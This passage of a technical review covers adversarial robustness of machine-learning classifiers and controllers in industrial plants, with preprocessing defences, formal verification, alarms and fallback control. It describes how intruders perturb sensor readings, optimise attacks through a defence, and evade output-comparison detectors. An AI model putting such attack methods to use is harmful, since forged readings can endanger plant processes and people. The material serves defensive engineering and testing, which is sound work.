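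A larger perturbation helps the defender only if another check detects it. A level reading that is wrong by 15 mm is still well within normal variation, so a range check would miss it, but a comparison with a second level sensor might catch it. The tenfold figure also applies only to this transfer attack. An intruder who suspects an autoencoder can train one on the same traffic, place it in front of the substitute model and optimise the perturbation through both.

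Physical limits are the defenders' best argument, because published attacks often ignore them. The Tennessee Eastman attacks perturb each 32-step window as a separate input. In a plant, the same reading appears in 32 consecutive windows, and an intruder must send one value for it without knowing the readings that follow. The benchmark's attacker has more freedom than a real intruder would have, so its white-box results may overstate the danger even where weak attacks understate it. In the accelerator study, however, a single smooth perturbation misled a classifier over many consecutive windows, so the limit doesn't rule such attacks out.

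Limiting the attacker's access also helps. Erba and colleagues found that their attacks became less effective as the attacker controlled fewer channels. In Kravchik and Shabtai's tests, modelling one additional variable prevented a concealed attack from emptying the tank. In the camera benchmark, the most robust controller averaged 0.58 when the attacker altered every image, 0.77 when the attacker altered every second image and 0.94 for every fourth. However, an intruder on a plant network can usually alter every reading from a compromised device, so a limit on how often the attacker can alter data is less reliable there than a limit on the number of channels.

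An attacker can learn the same physical relationships that restrict the attack. In the WADI tests, forging the readings of four sensors was enough to hide most attacks. Erba and colleagues distinguish an intruder who can pick the most useful sensors from one who gets only those connected to a single compromised PLC. The second case is the more realistic one to test for most plants.

Physical limits should therefore be part of the adaptive test, not a substitute for it. In a test for a plant, the attacker would know the model f and the preprocessing step T in full, but could alter only the channels of a device that an intruder could plausibly take over. The attacker would also have to choose one forged value per reading, in time order. Engineers would then raise the attacker's budget until the attack succeeds, with and without preprocessing, and compare the two budgets with what the plant's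 other checks can detect. No published test of rounding or an autoencoder on industrial data appears to have done this.

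## Proving robustness of the preprocessing and the model together

Even when an adaptive attack fails, a better attack might succeed. Randomised smoothing addresses this by providing a certificate of robustness that holds with high probability. If the preprocessing and the model are deterministic, a verifier, which is a program that calculates with whole sets of inputs instead of single ones, can provide a certificate that doesn't depend on chance.

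### The property to prove

For a fault diagnoser, the property is that the class stays the same:

class of f(T(x + δ)) = class of f(T(x)), for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

For a controller, it is that the command moves by no more than a chosen bound β:

|f(T(x + δ)) − f(T(x))| ≤ β, for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ εᵢ

The perturbation δ is added to the raw signal, before the preprocessing T. Each reading can have its own budget εᵢ, which is zero for sensors the intruder cannot reach. A proof covers one input x, such as one window of readings, so engineers would repeat it over many recorded windows and report the share proved robust.

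Verifying f alone may not be enough, because T can enlarge a change to the input. Suppose a verifier shows that f gives the same answer for any change of up to 0.03 around the rounded readings. In the earlier tank example, rounding could turn a change of 0.03 into one of 0.25, which this proof does not cover. Normalisation can also enlarge a change. If T divides each window by its own spread, and a steady sensor has a spread of 0.1, a change of 0.03 becomes about 0.3. Averages and medians never increase the largest change in their inputs, so with either of these as T, a proof for f with a budget of 0.03 also holds for f(T(x)).

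Verifying f alone can also fail a robust pipeline, because the check covers inputs that T never produces. After normalisation, every window has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, and changing a single value breaks this. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, the April 2026 study from the particle-physics laboratory CERN, proves that any range of allowed changes around a normalised window, however small, includes windows that no raw signal could produce. An attack or counterexample found in that range may therefore be impossible in operation.

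### Interval propagation by hand

The simplest way to verify a pipeline is to replace each reading with the interval it could lie in and pass the intervals through every step. For example, a pipeline might round a reading of 1.05 to the nearest multiple of 0.25 and then apply the control rule u = 2x. The boundary between rounding to 1.00 and rounding to 1.25 is 1.125.

| Budget | Possible raw readings | Possible rounded readings | Command with rounding | Command without rounding |
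|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 to 1.10 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 to 1.15 | 1.00 or 1.25 | 2.0 or 2.5 | 1.9 to 2.3 |

With a budget of 0.05, rounding keeps the command constant, while the unrounded command can vary by 0.2. Once the budget reaches 0.075, the distance from the reading to the cell boundary, the rounded command can jump by 0.5. At a budget of 0.10, the unrounded command can vary by only 0.4. If the plant can tolerate a deviation of 0.3 from the normal command, the controller without rounding passes at 0.10 and the one with rounding fails.

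A neural network needs the same calculation for every layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, and the layer multiplies them by weights W and adds b, its outputs have

midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| contains the sizes of the weights without their signs. For a single linear output, the half-width is ε times the sum of all |wᵢ|, which is exactly what FGSM achieves, so the bound is as tight as possible. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone, so an interval from −1 to 3 becomes 0 to 3.

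Over several layers, interval arithmetic produces intervals that are too wide because it does not track when two quantities depend on the same reading. Suppose a network computes 2x as 3x − x, where the reading x is between 1.0 and 1.1. The first term lies between 3.0 and 3.3 and the second between 1.0 and 1.1, so interval arithmetic puts the difference between 1.9 and 2.3. The true range is 2.0 to 2.2. This error, called over-approximation, never makes an unsafe pipeline appear safe, but it can prevent a proof that a safe pipeline is safe.

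Better verifiers describe each neuron's output by straight lines instead of plain intervals, which preserves much of the dependence on the inputs. Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the lines for a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative l and a positive h:

h/(h − l) · z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h/(h − l) · (z − l)

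With l = −1 and h = 3, the lines are 0.75z and 0.75(z + 1). If the resulting bounds are too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into one case with z negative and one with z positive. The ReLU is exactly linear in each case. Each split can double the number of cases, and finding the exact output range of a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every network.

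### Encoding each transformation

To verify the whole pipeline, engineers have to write T in operations that the verifier supports.

Linear filters are the easiest to verify together with the model. A moving average over a window is a fixed set of weights, so it becomes an extra first layer without an activation function. An exponential filter is also linear, but its output depends on a value stored before the window began, so that value has to be an additional input with its own interval. If the attack has been running for a long time with a budget of ε, the stored value can be wrong by up to ε.

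A median consists of comparisons:

median(a, b, c) = max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c))

A network can compute each comparison with a ReLU, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b). A median of three needs three ReLUs, so filtering a window of 1,664 readings adds about 5,000. Many of these are easy to handle because the readings differ by more than twice the perturbation budget, so no allowed perturbation can change which is larger. Plain interval bounds can be computed without the ReLUs. Raising an input never lowers the median, so the median's smallest possible value is the median of the lower limits and its largest is the median of the upper limits.

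Rounding to a grid of width Δ uses the floor function, which rounds down to a whole number:

T(x) = Δ · floor(x/Δ + 1/2)

The verifier has to check every grid point the reading could reach. With a budget of 0.03 and cells 0.25 wide, about 24% of readings are close enough to a cell boundary to have two possible values. An input of 52 readings would have 12 or 13 uncertain readings and several thousand combinations, which a server can check individually if the network is small. An input of 1,664 readings would have about 400 uncertain readings and 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations, so the verifier has to replace each pair of possible values with the whole range between them, which brings back over-approximation.

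An autoencoder needs no special encoding because it is itself a network whose layers come before the model's. This approach cannot handle diffusion purification, because purification gives random output and runs a large network about 150 times.

Normalisation is easy to verify if it subtracts a fixed mean and divides by a fixed spread, both taken from the training data, because it is then just another linear layer. It is hard to verify if T calculates the mean and spread from the window itself, because every output then depends on every reading through a square, a square root and a division. For example, a window with two readings, 1.0 and 3.0, has a mean of 2.0 and a spread of 1.0, so the normalised values are −1 and 1. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 per reading cannot change these values, because the lower of two readings always lies one spread below their mean and the higher one spread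 above. Interval arithmetic, however, puts the first reading minus the mean between −1.2 and −0.8 and the spread between 0.9 and 1.1, so the first normalised value appears to lie anywhere from −1.33 to −0.73.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best overview of current tools is an annual competition in which the organisers run every verifier on the same benchmarks and comparable hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reported eleven teams and 30 benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. It combines linear bounds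 with branch and bound on a graphics card.

The table shows the benchmarks most relevant to a preprocessing pipeline.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Questions decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of an aircraft component, from sensor windows | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image-generating network followed by a digit classifier | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 72 of 72 |
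| Power-grid settings, with a check of physical limits | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 68 of 69 |
| Photograph classifier VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued activations | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

The aircraft benchmark is the closest to industrial fault diagnosis. Its networks use readings from several sensors over a window of time to estimate how long a component will last, and the published scores imply that the best tool solved every verification problem. The Tennessee Eastman networks, with 152,000 to 3.5 million parameters and 1,664 inputs, are not much larger than the aircraft networks. However, the robustness problems in the aircraft benchmark allow changes to only 2 to 16 inputs. Verifying robustness against an intruder who controls one sensor throughout a 32-step window would involve 32 inputs,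 which seems feasible, but verifying it against an attack on all 1,664 inputs is much harder.

The second row is encouraging for autoencoders because six tools decided all 72 questions about one network feeding another. The power grid networks include squares, sines and cosines, so verifiers can handle some nonlinear steps. However, the tools' results differed on these networks, with α,β-CROWN deciding 68 questions and PyRAT, a verifier from the French research organisation CEA, deciding 40.

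PyRAT's developers list the floor function, which rounds down, among its supported operations, but there is little evidence of how well verification tools handle rounding. The closest test is the traffic-sign benchmark, whose networks round their internal values to −1 or 1. No tool proved any of its 45 cases robust. This is limited evidence against rounding, because at least 36 of the cases have real counterexamples, so no tool could have proved them robust, and a plant would round only at the input, not in later layers.

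The competition's transformer benchmark suggests that normalisation by the input's own statistics may be hard to verify. Transformers normally include such a step, called layer normalisation. The team that supplied the benchmark replaced it with batch normalisation, which uses fixed statistics, and shrank the networks to about 70,000 parameters. Even then, α,β-CROWN decided only 123 of 200 questions within 100 seconds each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but almost none of the questions has a known counterexample that could expose a false proof.

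Verifiers contain bugs. The competition's organisers recorded one incorrect answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers wrote it in two months, mostly with an AI coding assistant. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the model on it, but a proof is harder to check, so a plant that relies on a proof should obtain it from two independent tools.

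Numerical precision is another weak point, and rounding makes it matter more. In a cruise-control benchmark with 50 questions, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. That adds up to 51, so at least one question received both answers. The rules allow this when a counterexample breaks the limit only within a tolerance of 0.0001, because different programs perform the same arithmetic slightly differently. In a plant, a reading a millionth from a cell boundary might round up on the PLC and down in the verifier, and the model's input would then differ by a whole cell. The verifier should therefore treat any reading that close to a boundary as if it could round either way.

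Training affects verification as much as network size does. Even for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. One such classifier was 84% accurate on clean images, and the tool certified 66% of images at a budget of 2/255 of the brightness range. At 8/255, a network of the same design was only 57% accurate on clean images, and the tool certified only 35%.

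A file format introduced in 2026 can express properties that link several networks, or several runs of one network. Engineers could use it to ask whether adding T changes a controller's command by more than, say, 2% anywhere in a given operating range. This would help them approve a preprocessing step in front of a model they had already validated.

### A preprocessing-aware test at CERN

*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* shows how much the result can depend on the preprocessing T. The crystals that steer stray particles in the Large Hadron Collider work only within a narrow range of angles, so operators rotate each one while two monitors record beam losses. A convolutional network classifies each window of the recording as showing good alignment, a shallower, unwanted effect, or neither. Before classification, T normalises each channel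 of the window by its own mean and spread and adds zeros at the start until the window has 630 samples.

The researchers wanted to know whether plausible disturbances could change the classification. They allowed a disturbance shared by both monitors, of up to 0.10 times each channel's spread, plus a separate one of up to 0.02 for each channel. To attack the deployed pipeline, they put a wrapper, a few extra calculation steps, in front of the network. The attack tool chooses numbers between −1 and 1, called v for the shared disturbance and w for the separate ones, and the wrapper turns them into a disturbed signal:

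x′ = x + σ(x) · (0.10 · v + 0.02 · w)

Here σ(x) is the channel's spread. The wrapper then normalises and pads x′ as the real pipeline does. Gradients flow through all these steps, so existing attack libraries work without modification, and every perturbation they find is one the pipeline could receive.

The table shows the share of 296 test windows for which PGD found no successful perturbation. The last column gives the share after the researchers ran each perturbation through the real pipeline and discarded those that were impossible or had no effect. The libraries are Foolbox and ART.

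| Attack | Library | Share according to the tool | Share after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the full pipeline | Foolbox | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Through the full pipeline | ART | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Mean and spread held at their original values | ART | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Changes to the added zeros allowed | ART | 71.6% | 91.9% |
| On the normalised window, corrected for padding and normalisation | Foolbox | 66.9% | 66.9% |
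| On the normalised window, without correction | Foolbox | 9.5% | 76.7% |

The usual attack on the network's own input would suggest that only 9.5% of windows are robust, whereas the estimate that accounts for the preprocessing pipeline is 79.4%. The attack understated robustness because it changed padding that is always zero and produced windows that normalisation rules out. The usual danger with preprocessing is that a test overstates robustness.

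The 79.4% is still optimistic. The same attack with the same settings left 83.8% of windows intact in the other library, so at least one of the two missed some effective perturbations. The corrected attack on the normalised window did more damage, probably because it did not have to disturb both channels together. Shared noise is a reasonable assumption for beam fluctuations, but an intruder with access to both channels could ignore it, so the 66.9% may be more relevant to a security assessment.

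The researchers used attacks because full verification was impractical. They could export the wrapped network in a standard format, but verifiers would need specially written bounds for the normalisation step. Plant operators who want a proof could avoid this by scaling with fixed values, but the model would then lose the protection that per-window normalisation provides against slow shifts in a sensor's average.

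Adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training the finished network on perturbed windows, raised robust accuracy at every budget. It rose from 87.2% to 91.9% at half the standard budget, from 79.4% to 86.2% at the standard budget, and from 39.2% to 57.8% at double, the largest gain at 18.6 percentage points. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, from 93.9% to 94.3%, whereas PGD training in the Tennessee Eastman benchmark lowered it by 13 points. The CERN dataset has only 1,689 labelled windows, so the perturbed copies may have helped just by adding training data.

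The smooth perturbation described earlier misled the network over many consecutive windows. It targeted 16 windows that showed good alignment, and the network reported the unwanted effect instead, which could lead an operator to miss the right angle and repeat the scan. Adjacent windows share all but their oldest and newest samples, so errors tend to persist. Once an attacker has fixed the earlier samples, a proof that the error ends at the next window only has to cover the newest sample in each channel. This is a much smaller problem, but it still includes the normalisation step, and the proof applies only to that history.

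### Following a closed loop over many steps

Proving that a controller is safe requires bounding its effect on the process over many steps, as well as bounding each command. Reachability analysis does this by calculating the set of states the process could be in after each step. It starts with a set of initial states, bounds the commands the controller could give, applies them to a model of the process, and repeats the calculation with the resulting set. The aim is usually to prove that these sets never include a forbidden state, such as an overflowing tank.

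For a simple rule, this can be done on paper. Suppose a controller corrects half of the measured level error at each step, an intruder can falsify the reading by up to 5 mm, and T rounds to cells 12.5 mm wide with the target in the middle of one. The rounded reading is then wrong by at most 5 + 6.25 = 11.25 mm. If h is the true error, the next error is at most

½|h| + ½ · 11.25 mm

Errors larger than 11.25 mm therefore shrink, and the level ends up within 11.25 mm of the target however long the attack lasts. Without rounding, the same argument gives a limit of 5 mm. Rounding can in fact allow errors close to the larger limit. If the level is 11 mm too high, the intruder can lower the reading to 6 mm above the target, which rounds to zero, so the controller never corrects the error.

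With a neural network, the sets have to come from a verifier, and over-approximation builds up from step to step. Under the same rule without rounding or an attack, for example, the controller halves an initial error between −10 and 10 mm at each step, so the error is at most 0.01 mm after ten steps. Plain intervals treat the level and the correction as unrelated, so the error bound grows to 10 + 5 = 15 mm after one step and 577 mm after ten. The calculation therefore cannot show that the process is stable.

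Reachability tools limit this growth by tracking how the command depends on the state and by dividing the initial set into small pieces. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four such tools on 12 simulated control tasks. The table shows how long each of three tools took to complete a proof.

| Task | Hidden layers | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
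|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a car | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 50 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steering a robot around an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| The same task, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | 30 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Holding a quadrotor at a set height | 3 layers of 64 | 50 | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |

The controllers in the competition have at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs, far fewer than verifiers can handle for a single decision. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach completed a proof only for an initial set a hundredth as wide in each direction. Balancing a pole on a cart requires 500 control steps, and CORA's proof, which took 227 seconds, covers only a reduced initial set. These horizons are less restrictive for slow processes,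 since 50 steps cover one second of pole balancing but two and a half hours at the Tennessee Eastman rate.

Robust training made CORA's proof for the robot about 180 times faster. The developers had trained that controller on sets of possible states instead of single states, which makes its output less sensitive and so keeps the calculated sets small. Operators who expect to need a closed-loop proof would benefit from planning for it during training.

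These benchmarks do not cover everything a preprocessing defence needs. They vary the initial state and, in one case, add a small disturbance, but the controller always reads the true state. An attack on the sensors would add new uncertainty at every step. Filters also add memory that the analysis would have to track. A nine-sample average of 52 sensors stores 416 earlier readings, and an exponential filter stores 52 values. Spacecraft docking is the only task whose report mentions preprocessing, which its developers encoded as linear layers. Neither CORA nor JuliaReach proved the full task, but Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear speed limit.

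The model of the loop also has to match the real loop in detail. The fourth tool, immrax, treats the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. With that simplification, it found that a pendulum controller violated its specification, although the other three tools had proved that the fixed-interval version met it. A proof that leaves out a filter's delay could be wrong in the same way.

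### Choosing the action with the best guaranteed value

If a verifier finds that a perturbation could change the command, the controller still has to do something. Everett and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a method that uses the bounds to choose the action. Like the action certificates of Wu and colleagues, it works with controllers that estimate a value for each action on a fixed list. At every step, the method does the following:

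1. Take all states within the perturbation budget of the received readings.
2. For each action, calculate a lower bound on the network's value over all those states.
3. Choose the action with the highest lower bound.

In this invented example, a controller decides whether to run a pump.

| Action | Value at the received readings | Bounds over all states within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pump on | 8.0 | 5.5 to 9.0 |
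| Pump off | 7.2 | 6.8 to 7.6 |

An ordinary controller would switch the pump on, but the certified one leaves it off because the value of leaving it off cannot fall below 6.8 if the true state is within the budget. The network needs no retraining, and the budget can differ between sensors, which suits readings with different units and accuracies. Everett and colleagues tested the method on pole balancing, the Atari game Pong and a simulated robot avoiding pedestrians, and found it more robust to noise and attacks.

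Adding a preprocessing step changes only the set of inputs in the second step of the method. With rounding and a few sensors, the controller can get exact bounds by evaluating every combination of grid points reachable within the budget. In the earlier example, with a reading of 1.05 and a budget of 0.10, it runs the network twice, at 1.00 and 1.25. With many sensors, the controller needs bounds from a verifier instead.

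The time needed to compute bounds depends on the network. The bounding method that Everett and colleagues adapted took up to 200 milliseconds for a small image classifier, which is too long for a control loop that runs ten times a second but negligible for one that runs every three minutes. They expected later methods to replace it, and linear-bound tools have since improved considerably, as the 2026 competition results show. Tighter bounds would also make the controller less cautious, because loose bounds can make a good action look risky.

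The guarantee applies to the network's estimate of the value, which may be wrong even with true readings. That estimate also assumes the process will develop as it did in training, so the certificate for one action does not account for an intruder who keeps falsifying the readings afterwards.

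## Plant-level testing, alarms, fallback control and approval

Proofs and attack tests describe a simplified plant, without the sticking valves, noisy wiring and late messages of a real one. Engineers therefore still need to test the preprocessing step T under conditions increasingly close to normal operation. CISA recommends testing AI systems first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems with real control hardware, and only then in the plant. The table applies this sequence to a preprocessing defence.

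| Stage | What it can show about T | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Lost accuracy, hidden faults, false alarms, success of adaptive attacks | How the process would respond to different commands |
| Simulation or digital twin | Closed-loop performance, with and without an attack | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Timing, memory use and arithmetic on the real controller | Real sensor noise and worn equipment |
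| Shadow running | Behaviour on live readings over weeks or months | The effects of the new controller's own commands |
| Limited live control | The actual effect on the process | Rare events, and attacks too dangerous to stage |

### From recordings to live control

Recordings let engineers replay months of operation in a few hours and add faults and attacks. The CERN team tested its alignment classifier this way. However, many plant databases save a new value only when a reading has changed by a set amount, so the recording may be coarser than the live signal. Rounding such data again removes little detail, so the test understates how much rounding would degrade the live signal.

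A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant, updated with live data from that plant. Unlike a recording, it responds to the controller's commands, so engineers can use it for closed-loop tests and to simulate attacks that last for hours. It needs realistic measurement noise, because noise can change the results. In the earlier example of rounding a tank's level readings, the noise-free level stayed within one cell for several steps before the drain valve opened. Noise of a few millimetres would push some readings over the cell boundary sooner, so the valve would open irregularly and the average error would probably be smaller.

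Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real controller to a simulated process, as Doumanidis and colleagues did with a PLC and a simulated desalination plant. Such a test shows whether T fits within the scan cycle and available memory. Engineers can also run the same recorded inputs through the PLC program and the version they tested earlier, then compare every output, which would reveal readings that round up on one machine and down on the other.

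In shadow running, the new controller receives live readings and calculates commands while the existing controller keeps operating the plant. The six months in which ENEOS's operators reviewed their controller's recommendations come close to this, as does Evonik's dashboard, but in both cases people could act on the recommendations, so the model had some influence on the process. Pure shadow running is safe for attack tests because the new controller has no influence on the process. Testers can falsify the shadow controller's copy of the readings while the plant runs on the true ones.

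Because a shadow controller does not influence the plant, testing one can also hide feedback problems. In the rounding example, a controller with exact readings holds the level 2.5 mm above the target. A shadow controller that rounds to the nearest 10 mm would round this offset to zero and keep its drain valve shut. Engineers would see a small, steady difference between the two commands, but not the limit cycle that would start if the rounding controller were operating the plant.

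Shadow running also has to last long enough to show that false alarms are rare. If a test produces none, the true average could still be as high as about three per test period, at 95% confidence. After two weeks without a false alarm, the true rate could therefore still be about one every five days. This assumes that the two weeks were typical and that false alarms occur independently.

Live control can then begin on one unit, within narrow limits and with operators watching. ENEOS ran its controller in this kind of trial for 35 days. No company with a documented installation appears to have published a test of a preprocessing defence at any of these stages.

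### Comparing outputs before and after preprocessing

A transformation can also serve as an alarm. The plant runs the model on both the raw and the transformed readings and measures how far the outputs differ:

d(x) = |f(x) − f(T(x))|

If d exceeds a threshold τ, the alarm sounds. For a classifier, d is the sum of the absolute differences in the class probabilities. Suppose a fault diagnoser gives "normal" 90% and "leak" 10% on the raw readings, but 20% and 80% after rounding. Then d is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, out of a possible 2.

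*Robustness of Machine Learning Systems*, a review of published defences by Brink, van Stijn and colleagues, describes this comparison as one way to detect adversarial inputs. The comparison comes from *Feature Squeezing*, a 2017 study by Xu and colleagues, who set the threshold so that about 5% of clean images would exceed it. They detected about 85% of manipulated CIFAR-10 photographs in tests where the attacker did not try to evade the detector.

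If only the alarm uses T, the valve command can still come from f(x), so filtering adds no delay to the control loop and rounding causes no limit cycle. Brink and colleagues warn that input defences can destroy useful information, and they recommend testing for this. When only the alarm uses T, that loss causes false alarms rather than wrong valve commands.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that it can miss an attack that shifts both outputs by about the same amount. Suppose a model adds up 50 readings, each with a weight of 0.2, and the readings are rounded to cells 0.25 wide. The difference d between the two outputs then depends only on the rounding errors. If the readings are spread evenly within their cells both before and after an attack, these errors look the same in both cases. The standard deviation of d is then about 0.10 whether or not an attack has raised the output by 1,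 so the alarm cannot detect the attack from d.

Detection therefore depends on the model being nonlinear. It works best against attacks that stop just past a decision boundary, such as Carlini–Wagner, and less well against those that go further beyond it.

When T is a filter, a constant sensor bias passes through unchanged and raises no alarm, whereas genuine disturbances do raise one. For example, a nine-sample average of readings taken once a second lags by four seconds. If a level rises by 2 mm a second, the raw and filtered readings differ by 8 mm. A controller that moves its valve by 0.5% per millimetre then gives commands 4 percentage points apart for the two readings. With a threshold of 3 points, every such disturbance would set off the alarm.

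### The number of false alarms

A controller that makes one decision a second makes 86,400 a day, so even a small false-positive rate produces many alarms.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day at one decision a second | False alarms a day at one decision every three minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,320 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 86 | 0.5 |
| 0.001% | 0.9 | 0.005 |

The alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 treats about 150 alarms a day as acceptable for one operator. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this detector alone would produce more than half that number. At the 5% rate used in image research, it would be unusable for fast control and a nuisance even for slow diagnosis.

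CISA advises operators to compare false positives with how often true positives occur. If an intruder attacks for one hour a year and the system makes one decision a second, an alarm that catches 90% of the attacked decisions raises 3,240 correct flags. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 31,500 normal decisions in the year, so only 9% of its flags are correct. With a false-positive rate of 5%, only 0.2% are correct.

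Waiting for several flags in a row before raising an alarm helps if false flags are independent. At a 5% rate, three consecutive decisions would all be flagged by chance about 11 times a day. But neighbouring decisions use nearly the same readings, so false flags tend to cluster. If the 4,320 daily flags came in runs of 20, a rule requiring three in a row would still raise an alarm for all 216 runs.

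Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (Ahsan and Liu, 2026) estimates that such alarms in industrial network monitoring could delay the investigation of genuine ones by up to two hours in a day.

### Detection results on industrial data

Few studies report how well such detectors work on industrial data. In *DODEM*, Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli (2023) tested two detectors on NASA's simulated engine data, which researchers use to predict how long an engine will last. They trained the detectors only on unmanipulated data. The better one, which looks for samples unusually far from their neighbours, had an average F2 score of 89%, compared with 63% for the other.

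The F2 score gives missed attacks more weight than false alarms, so a detector can score well despite many false alarms. A detector that caught every attack would score 89% even if 38% of its alarms were false. Attacks are far rarer in a plant than in a test set, so a much larger share of its alarms would be false there.

Gungor and colleagues used the detector to choose between two models, sending flagged data to an adversarially trained model and all other data to an ordinary one. They report that this made predictions up to 64.6% more robust than those of the ordinary model alone. Their attacks targeted the prediction model, so the detection score does not measure how well the detector would work against an attacker who also tried to evade it.

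An adaptive attacker can do this by changing the goal of the search:

maximise J(f(x′), y) − μ · d(x′)

The weight μ sets how much priority the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. If the preprocessing step T is rounding, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) supplies an approximate gradient in place of the missing one. The search then tends towards perturbations that mislead the model equally before and after preprocessing.

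Later evidence suggests that such attackers often succeed. In the liquid-mixing tests by Pasikhani and colleagues, neural detectors missed nearly all attacks by a fully informed attacker. Kaul, Babar and colleagues write in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) that adaptive attackers routinely bypass older detectors, including feature squeezing and MagNet.

Kaul and colleagues' method rounds each pixel to a nearby prime number, with a secret bit determining whether it rounds up or down, so 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41. The detector checks whether an image's neighbours among the rounded images are similar to its neighbours in the network's internal representation. Kaul and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that attacks create a mismatch between the two, and they report strong results against adaptive attackers. However, they tested only images, and the rounding depends on a secret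 that an intruder might steal along with the model. No one appears to have tested an output-comparison alarm on process readings against an attacker who knows about it.

### Fallback control and independent protection

An alarm needs a planned response. CISA recommends setting thresholds at which a plant returns to control without AI, and deciding in advance how to bypass or replace the AI system. The usual replacement is a fallback controller, which is simple, separately validated, and takes over when the learned controller is not trusted.

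A conventional fallback controller responds in proportion to small changes in a sensor reading. If it moves a valve by 0.5% per millimetre of level, a 1.5 mm perturbation moves the valve by 0.75%, and perturbing other sensors as well cannot make that much worse. But the fallback usually reads the same sensors as the learned controller. If an intruder has raised the level reading by 100 mm, the fallback will wrongly drain the tank, as the learned controller would. For large forgeries, the plant needs voting between independent sensors or a manual check.

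The fallback should track the current valve position while it waits, so that the valve does not jump when the fallback takes over. It also needs a minimum running time, because rapid switching between controllers can itself disturb the process. With this minimum, each false alarm keeps the learned controller off for longer. If each alarm starts 30 minutes of fallback control, a detector that makes one decision a second with a false-positive rate of 0.1% lets the learned controller run for about 17 minutes between false alarms, or 36% of the time. Raising that share to 95% requires a false-positive rate of about 0.003%. An intruder who can trigger the alarm at will can keep the learned controller switched off.

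Limits on a learned controller's actions work even without an alarm. The control program can restrict the controller to a permitted range of valve positions and limit how much each command may differ from the last. Suppose the worst permitted position adds a net two cubic metres an hour to a tank ten square metres in area. The level then rises by at most 20 cm an hour, so with one metre of free space operators have at least five hours to react. This holds however the attacker produced the command, provided the attacker cannot change the limits. But operators still need a trustworthy level reading to notice the rise.

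The last layer is a safety instrumented system, which shuts down equipment when a measurement passes a dangerous limit. For example, a high-level switch can close the inlet valve. The safety system needs its own sensors, logic and valves, and should receive raw readings. Independence from the learned model is not enough by itself, because attackers can target the safety system directly. The Triton malware, discovered in 2017, targeted the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The safety system should therefore also sit on a separate network.

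### BALLAST

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a physics check can veto the decisions of a learned component. It studies a defence that keeps changing the network addresses in a water-treatment plant so that intruders cannot map the network. A badly timed change can delay a control message and leave a valve in the wrong position. A reinforcement-learning agent proposes the changes, and a separately trained neural network, serving as a digital twin, forecasts how the process will behave over the next ten seconds.

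The alarm limits for the first tank are 500 and 800 mm. BALLAST adds a safety margin of 30 mm at each end and another 11 mm for forecast error, so it approves a change only if the forecast level stays between about 541 and 759 mm. Otherwise, the old addresses remain in use.

A further check does not rely on the forecast. It compares the change in the tank's volume with the inflow minus the outflow:

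r = |dV/dt − inflow + outflow|

If r exceeds 0.35 cubic metres an hour while the forecast and the sensors agree, BALLAST alerts the operators that someone may have manipulated the readings. A slow attack could stay below this threshold. In a tank with an area of ten square metres, for example, a forged level could drift by up to 35 mm an hour without triggering the alert. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues also state that the check fails if an attacker falsifies the readings and the command records consistently.

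In 50 half-hour tests, BALLAST cut the share of an intruder's probes that reached a working address from 99.5% to 14.8%, and the process never left its safe range. The process left that range five times with a similar learned defence that lacked the physics check, and eight times with BALLAST without its veto.

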